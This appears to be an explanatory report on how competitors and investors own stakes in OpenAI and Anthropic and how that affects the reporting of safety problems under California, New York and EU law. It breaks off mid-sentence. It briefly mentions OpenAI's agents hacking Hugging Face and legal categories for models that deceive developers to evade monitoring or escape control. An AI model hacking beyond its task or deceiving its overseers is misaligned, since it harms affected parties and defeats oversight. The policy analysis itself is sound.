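# Ownership of frontier AI developers by competitors and investors, and its effect on the reporting of safety problems

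## Who owns the leading AI developers?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They need vast amounts of computing power, much of it from a few cloud providers, companies that rent out the machines in their data centres. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

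These three companies also own shares in frontier developers, resell the developers' models to business customers and build competing models. If one of them finds a serious safety problem in a developer's model, such as a failed safeguard or a capability that could help someone build a weapon, it has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Its investment, its supply contracts and its rivalry with the developer all bear on that decision. The developer faces a similar decision about its own models, and depends on some of the same companies as shareholders, suppliers or both. How much each side has at stake depends on how ownership is divided.

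### Why developers take money from their suppliers

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, which takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The developer pays for this computing before it has a product to sell. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of the 2026 sum went to answering paying customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess at demand and sign contracts long before the revenue arrives.

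In 2025 Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of $8 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Venture capital funds have covered part of the shortfall, and they led the $65 billion round that Anthropic closed in May 2026. But cloud providers and chip makers can supply computing capacity, which funds cannot. They also have a reason to invest that funds lack, because the developer will spend much of its money with them.

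### Three forms of ownership

Some developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta builds its models in-house. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, only in Alphabet, which also owns Google's search engine and YouTube.

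OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies in which a competitor can hold a minority stake. Google owns more than a tenth of Anthropic, while Gemini competes with Claude for the same customers. Cross-ownership is when one company holds a stake in another that it competes with or supplies. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that such stakes are hedges. If Google's own models fall behind, Google still gains from Claude's success. Siegler also suspected that the buyers avoid taking controlling stakes only because doing so would attract scrutiny. This is a guess about motive, though Amazon and Google both have contractual limits on how much of Anthropic they can own.

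Hardware suppliers also hold stakes. Nvidia, whose chips run much of the industry, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its rival AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's May round, The Decoder reported. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, could acquire shares through a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic pay some of its equipment rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, the notes carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price.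 Broadcom could therefore end up owning more of Anthropic if Anthropic does poorly.

An investor can be both a competitor and a supplier, as Amazon is to Anthropic. A shareholder that is also the company's supplier, reseller, customer or competitor is called a strategic investor. Amazon can profit from a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares, from renting machines to Anthropic and from selling Claude, but it can also lose customers to Claude. ICONIQ Capital, an investment firm with a reported $17 billion stake in Anthropic, is not a strategic investor, because it makes money only if the shares gain value.

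Common ownership means that the same investor holds stakes in several competing companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank is the notable exception among major investors. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said in November 2026 that he had turned down an investment in Anthropic because SoftBank was already backing OpenAI, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

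### Anthropic's shareholders after the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The offering and a private sale to technology companies together raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. WGCU called the offering the biggest initial public offering (IPO) in history.

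Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to list in the United States, and the amended version of 17 November gave exact figures for stakes that outsiders had until then estimated. Amazon would hold 14.7% of all Anthropic stock after the listing and Google 13.7%, Asianet Newsable reported. Those percentages were based on a price between $70 and $78 and a smaller sale than the one that took place, so the true figures are probably slightly lower. Amazon and Google are the only large shareholders named in the prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*; holders below 5% that sold no shares in the offering are not listed individually.

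Both companies hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits and value as ordinary shares but no vote. If Amazon sells a Class N share to an unrelated buyer, the share becomes an ordinary Class A share with one vote, as Infobae explained. Amazon's 14.7% of the company amounts to 33.9% of Class N, which implies that about 43% of Anthropic's stock currently has no vote. The founders hold voting control through a separate share class.

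Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in the private placement, at the IPO price of $83 a share. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each. The other five buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The shares amount to only about 2.4% of Anthropic, but the buyers range from chip designers and manufacturers to memory makers and data centre operators.

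Amazon and Google cannot quickly sell their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's agreement with the banks that ran the IPO lets it sell only 1.8% of its holding after 27 days and can restrict sales for up to a year, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*. Through most of 2027, then, anything that moves Anthropic's share price also changes the value of a stake that Amazon mostly cannot sell.

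### OpenAI's shareholders

OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a planned listing, probably to 2027, after OpenAI's agents hacked into the software platform Hugging Face. Without a public prospectus, researchers have to piece together the company's ownership from investors' own accounts and press reports.

A restructuring in October 2025 left OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the business, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft held about 27%. New investors have since diluted Microsoft's share to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). If the Foundation's share has shrunk at the same rate, it is now about 23%. Although the two holdings are similar in size, the Foundation has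 far more power because only it appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*.

Most of the dilution came from one funding round. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). SoftBank paid its last instalment in October, which brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. Amazon had made $35 billion of its investment conditional, and the conditions reportedly included a stock-market listing or the arrival of human-level AI. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, although neither had happened. It did not explain why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026).

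Amazon paid $50 billion for roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon completes $50bn investment in OpenAI* (2026). The stake is preferred stock that converts to common stock if OpenAI goes public, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Nvidia paid $30 billion in the same round but has not published its percentage. On the same terms as Amazon's, $30 billion would buy about 3%.

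All four corporate investors also do business with OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The February deal added $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI gets $110 billion in funding from a trio of tech powerhouses* (2026). OpenAI will also use five gigawatts of Nvidia-based computing capacity, according to ETV Bharat's *Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank Fuel OpenAI's Growth* (2026). SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project.

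Main disclosed holders of OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026:

| Developer | Holder | Share | Form | Votes | Supply relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025; about 23% now (estimate) | Equity of the original nonprofit | Appoints the board | None |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 24% (September 2026) | Equity from the 2025 restructuring | Does not appoint the board | $250 billion of additional Azure services; share of OpenAI's revenue |
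| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | Equity built up over several rounds | Does not appoint the board | Partner in Stargate data centres |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 5% | Preferred stock; becomes common stock at a listing | Does not appoint the board | AWS contract of $38 billion plus $100 billion |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3% (estimate) | Equity from the February 2026 round | Does not appoint the board | Chips for five gigawatts of capacity |
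| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7%; 23.8% if all its notes converted | Class N stock and convertible notes | None | At least $110 billion of computing to April 2036; resells Claude |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7% | Class N stock | None | At least $121.3 billion of computing to July 2033; resells Claude |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Under 5% | Includes non-voting stock from the placement | None on placement shares | At least $44.9 billion of computing from November 2026; offers Claude on Azure |
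| Anthropic | Nvidia | Under 5% | Includes $10 billion of non-voting stock from the placement | None on placement shares | Chips, largely through cloud companies |
| Anthropic | AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC Partners | Under 5% each | Includes non-voting stock from the placement | None on placement shares | Chips, memory and equipment, including about $161 billion of Broadcom-related leases |

### How a 12% cap fits with a 14.7% stake

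Amazon's entry has two percentages because much of its investment took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the lower price, $1 million of notes becomes roughly 478,000 shares, which were worth nearly $40 million at the IPO price of $83. Because converting is worth so much more than repayment, the value of these notes rises and falls with the share price almost as if they were stock, although they are formally loans.

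If Amazon converted all its convertible holdings, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic. It has not done so because of an ownership cap, which Infobae put at 12%. According to the prospectus, Amazon "has elected not to waive" this cap, so lifting it seems to be at least partly Amazon's choice. Google has not reached its cap of 14.99%.

Yet 14.7% is more than 12%, so the two figures can hardly be percentages of the same total. Infobae gave no formula for the cap. Amazon's converted holding is about 1.92 billion shares, which is 14.7% of the roughly 13.1 billion shares in existence after the listing and would be 12% of 16 billion. A total near 16 billion is plausible if the cap also counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. These include nearly 1.6 billion shares for Amazon's own unconverted notes, as well as employees' options and stock awards. Alternatively,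 the cap may apply only to shares that come from notes and exclude other stock that Amazon already owned. Under either reading, Amazon has stayed within its limit.

The larger percentage matters more for Amazon's incentives. Protos calculated that Amazon's whole position in Anthropic was worth $386 billion at the start of December, or 13.6% of Amazon's market value. Amazon had paid $18 billion for it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that, as recently as April, a company filing had put the holding at about $74 billion.

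### How the money circulates

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described both deals. Anthropic's spending commitment was six times the maximum investment in the Microsoft deal and more than four times the maximum in the Amazon deal.

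Compute commitments are contracts to buy a set amount of computing power over several years. Anthropic's had reached $895.4 billion by its prospectus amendment of 2 November 2026, almost seven times its cash and short-term investments, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $70 billion is due within a year of the end of September, roughly half of the total by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. Commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, all Anthropic shareholders, make up about $437 billion, or just under half of the total.

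Smaller totals still circulate. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion, based on a confidential draft that covered six partners. Anthropic left the total blank in the first public version of its prospectus, on 26 October, and MarketWatch added up the separate contracts to estimate a total of up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The November figure comes from Anthropic itself, but about $214 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. It also leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

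Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud providers are the hardest to leave. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement. The contracts with its largest shareholders bind it well into the 2030s. Its contract with SpaceX, a direct competitor with no reported stake in Anthropic, is worth up to $120.5 billion but is much easier to leave. From March 2027, Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice.

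Amazon and Google also earn money by reselling Claude to their cloud customers, in Amazon's case through a service called Bedrock. They take a cut, which Anthropic counts among its sales and marketing costs. Those costs came to about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on margins calculated by Tom's Hardware, and were 16 times as high as a year earlier. The resellers' cut is smaller than that, because the costs also include Anthropic's own marketing. Amazon and Google can therefore earn from Anthropic through a rising share price, computing contracts and resale fees, while Claude competes with their own models.

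In Anthropic's case, such deals are only partly circular, though critics of the AI boom often describe them as the same money going round. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, well above its computing bill, and that money ultimately comes from customers who use Claude. Anthropic also had not passed its investors' cash straight back to them. Of the $141.1 billion it had raised by the end of June, it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

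Anthropic depends on its strategic investors more for computing power and access to customers than for cash. It acknowledged this in its draft prospectus, which listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors all at once. Anthropic warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if a supplier cut off its computing power or raised the price.

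## Who has to report a safety problem, and to whom?

Suppose that engineers at Amazon, while testing Claude for their cloud customers, find a serious jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon could give Anthropic private notice and tell no one else. It could also make a third-party report, which means telling the authorities about a problem in someone else's model. Once Anthropic knows of the flaw, it has to decide whether to make a self-report, which means telling the authorities or the public about a problem in its own model.

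In California, New York and the European Union, the company that developed the model must report incidents. An investor such as Amazon may report a problem to the authorities, but these rules don't require it to, and they barely cover private reports. The law mainly protects individual employees who report problems, and in the United States mostly those who work for the developer.

### California's SB 53

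The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" in one of its own models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

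- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numerical settings that make up the model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

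A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Investors' losses from falling share prices do not count as property damage, so they cannot make a flaw qualify as an incident.

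Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. A jailbreak that nobody has exploited therefore falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is, so Anthropic would not have to report the one in the example. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

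In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state announced its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The narrow 2025 definition applies until legislators amend the statute.

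Neither a minority stake nor a hosting contract requires an investor to report a developer's safety incidents. Google trains its own models and may have to report incidents involving Gemini, but it has no duty to report incidents involving Claude. If thieves stole Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre and someone died as a result, Anthropic would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. If Amazon found out first, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone. Privately notifying the developer can start the 15-day period, because a developer that has received good evidence of an incident can hardly claim not to have discovered it.

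SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The reporter does not have to disclose a shareholding or a competing product. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, and a warning from an investor such as Amazon counts as a report from the public.

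California exempts self-reports from its public records law, so a report does not automatically reach the developer's customers and shareholders. This removes one reason to hide a problem. But the penalty for hiding one is small, at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty, and late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

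### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The act covers the same four categories of incident as SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report them. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A detailed private notice from an investor could therefore start it before the developer has finished its own investigation.

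Outsiders may report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, but as in California, they don't have to. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to file a statement identifying their owners, according to the final text in the State Senate's *S. 8828*. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds an interest of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only those with 50% or more.

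OpenAI, which is still private, will have to name Microsoft, SoftBank and the OpenAI Foundation. Amazon's stake in OpenAI, roughly 5%, is right at the threshold. Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will not have to name Amazon or Google. A New York official who receives a warning about ChatGPT from Microsoft will be able to look up Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in the state's files, but those files will not show Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

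### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union defines a reportable event more broadly. Under Article 3 of its AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

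A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, as did Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their own models. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. It would usually not cover a jailbreak that no one has exploited, because the jailbreak has not yet led to harm.

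| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developer, on its own models | Developer, on its own models | Provider, on its own models |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
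| Duty on an investor or cloud provider | None | None | None |
| Route for outsiders | Public reporting channel | Public reporting channel | Formal complaint by companies that build on the model |
| Must an outsider reveal its stake? | No | No, but private developers must list owners of 5% or more | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

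On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the European maximum would be close to $140 million.

Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can also file a complaint with the AI Office if it believes the model's provider has broken the Act. Amazon or Microsoft could qualify where they use Claude in their own products. The company must set out the facts, the provisions it thinks were broken and its reasons for suspecting a breach, but it need not disclose that it owns shares in the provider or competes with it.

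### Has federal law displaced the state rules?

The federal government has not overridden state AI laws so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court (Executive Order 14365). The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out. The Justice Department has since folded the litigation task force into a broader one, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

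Congress could change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author. The new version's chances in the House improve in January, when Democrats take control. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December.

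California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Davis Polk found no such standard when New York's law was signed. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for companies that sell models to defence or intelligence agencies.

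### What the order of 2 June 2026 asks of developers

Trump's order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework through which developers engage with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Developers first work with officials to determine whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a government-managed review window and classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers.

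The government gets up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines.

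A developer that takes part in the framework may show officials a dangerous capability before release. But the framework is an agreement about access and does not require anyone to report flaws discovered after release. It is addressed to developers, so it does not require an investor who learns of a flaw early to report it either. Although the framework is voluntary, it does not limit the government's other powers, which officials used that same month to impose export controls on Anthropic.

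### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November brought it under securities law, which focuses on what investors need to know. A listed company must disclose what particular forms require, and it must not mislead investors with false statements or half-truths. It does not have to announce every important fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b).

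The standard for a prospectus is stricter. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document left out a material fact that it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic knew of a serious safety problem before its shares went on sale, the question in court would be whether the problem was material.

Under the test the Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that might happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh both its probability and the size of its effect. A safety problem's commercial importance may not match its danger. A jailbreak that makes it easier to build a weapon may have no visible effect on revenue, while a fairly harmless failure could drive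 away a large customer. Anthropic's directors must also consider the public because it is a public-benefit corporation, but this does not change the securities test.

Companies must also list the main risks to their business, and these warnings can themselves mislead. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that warned of possible safety failures while concealing a material one that had already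 occurred.

A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of Claude's weights could qualify. A model breaking into another company's systems probably would not, because the rule covers threats to the reporting company's own systems and information. OpenAI is a private company, so it does not have to file these reports, but the anti-fraud rules still apply when it sells shares privately.

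Amazon, Google and Microsoft have disclosure duties to their own shareholders. Amazon's stake in Anthropic accounts for so much of Amazon's market value that a flaw badly damaging Anthropic could be material to Amazon too. Amazon would then have to avoid misleading its shareholders about the investment, but it could do that by describing the financial effect, without explaining the flaw to a safety authority.

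Securities law also requires less disclosure of Amazon's and Google's stakes than their size suggests. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock generally has to report the holding to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule excludes non-voting classes, so it seems not to apply to Class N. Officials can look up both stakes in Anthropic's November prospectus, but those figures will go out of date.

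### The FTC's demands

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that it also demanded some marketing materials. These documents fit the agency's power over unfair or deceptive practices, because investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what it knew. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

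An investigation of this kind can cover incidents that SB 53 leaves out, because the FTC does not need 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage to open a case. It can also extend to investors. The agency planned to send demands to third parties, which CBS News described as organisations and Engadget as AI companies, but neither outlet named them. If Amazon or Microsoft received one, it could have to hand over what it knew about a developer's safety problems, but that duty would begin only when the FTC asked.

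### Who is protected for speaking up?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting either. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

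The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to shareholders, so an Anthropic safety researcher who took a concern to Amazon, a large investor, could not rely on it. Legislators removed protection for contractors from the bill before it passed. Employees outside the covered group can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law, but an unexploited jailbreak may not break any law. New York's Act contains no whistleblower protection.

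Anthropic's listing gave its staff another way to report problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report suspected securities fraud if they work for a listed company or one of its contractors. The SEC also pays rewards to individuals whose information leads to large penalties, and it forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it. These rules help someone who believes that a company has misled investors about safety, but they are of little use to someone who knows only that a model is dangerous.

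The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including individual shareholders and the staff of suppliers, so an Amazon engineer working with Claude in Europe could qualify. Some of the protection extends to the employer of the person who reports, which could matter if a developer retaliated by cancelling a contract with that employer.

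In the United States, a business that petitions the government, including by reporting a rival, is generally immune from antitrust claims over the petition, even if it hopes to harm a competitor. This immunity, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, does not cover sham petitions or excuse a breach of contract. Amazon could therefore warn federal officials about Claude without volunteering that it owns part of Anthropic and sells competing models. If the officials asked about those interests, however, knowingly lying to them would be a federal crime.

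## Why might an owner's interests change what gets reported?

The law mostly lets the company that finds a jailbreak decide how to handle it if nobody has exploited it, and that company will usually consider what a report would cost. A simple model makes the comparison clearer by treating each company as a single decision-maker that counts everything in dollars. In real companies, the engineers who find a flaw may not know how it would affect the share price, and some people report dangers because they think it is right. But the model does show whether ownership makes a company more or less likely to report.

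### When does a developer report its own flaw?

Suppose that Anthropic finds a serious flaw in Claude. If it conceals the flaw, there is a chance *p* that a customer, a researcher or an accident exposes it anyway. Exposure would cost Anthropic an amount *C* in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If it makes a self-report, it pays a cost *R* for certain: a delayed release, lost sales during repairs, and perhaps worse terms from investors. A developer that cares only about money reports when

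*p* × *C* > *R*

Suppose a developer that conceals a safety problem has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of concealment is then $200 million, and the developer would report the problem if reporting cost less than that.

Fines make up little of *C*. The maximum European fine for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue, is close to $140 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost is $14 million. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a report that interrupted its sales for four hours would cost more than the expected fine. Developers usually don't have to report an unexploited jailbreak, so they normally face no fine for concealing one. The main financial risks of concealment are therefore lost customers and shareholder lawsuits, such as the one Alphabet settled for $350 million.

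Ownership affects both sides of the inequality. *R* is larger when a developer is waiting for money. Most of the money in Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic was to come later, and a developer in that position has a reason to postpone bad news if it fears the investor will withhold the rest. But an investor that tests the model also raises *p*. Once Amazon has privately told Anthropic about a jailbreak, Anthropic has to consider that Amazon might tell officials too. If *p* rises from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of concealment in the example rises from $200 million to $1 billion. But *p* rises only if Anthropic believes Amazon would tell officials, which is doubtful if Amazon would lose billions by doing so.

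Fear of lawsuits can also discourage reporting, because a report can be used as evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that companies suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, as some already do in cyber insurance. Companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer to hire lawyers rather than safety engineers. A developer that fears lawsuits may also avoid looking closely for flaws, so that it can't be accused of hiding them.

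Harm to other people enters *C* only if those people can make the developer pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of any accidents. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its fees don't capture the full benefit to its customers. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. A strategic investor might partly correct this underinvestment. If Amazon builds Claude into its own products, it bears some of the losses that Anthropic would otherwise ignore, so it has a reason to press for a repair.

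### What does an investor compare?

An investor that finds the flaw can stay silent, tell only the developer or go to the authorities. Suppose first that it goes to the authorities and the news becomes public. It loses *S*, the fall in the value of its stake, and *B*, the profit it would have made on cloud services and resale. It gains *G*, the profit from customers who switch to its own competing product. It also avoids an expected harm, *A*, which includes its liability as the model's host and the much larger fall in its stake that a disaster would cause. Compared with silence, reporting pays when

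*G* + *A* > *S* + *B*

Private notice is often cheaper for the investor, because the developer may fix the flaw without publicity. If the chance of that is *q*, the investor avoids *q* × *A* of expected harm and keeps its stake and sales intact. Its only cost, *k*, is small and mostly legal, because if the flaw later hurts someone, the notice proves that the investor knew about it.

If the flaw hardly threatens the investor, so that *q* × *A* is smaller than *k*, silence is the cheapest choice. If the threat is larger and the developer is likely to act, the investor tells only the developer. It goes to the authorities when the harm that private notice would fail to prevent, together with the gain to its own product, exceeds the cost of publicity. Ignoring the small cost *k*, the condition is

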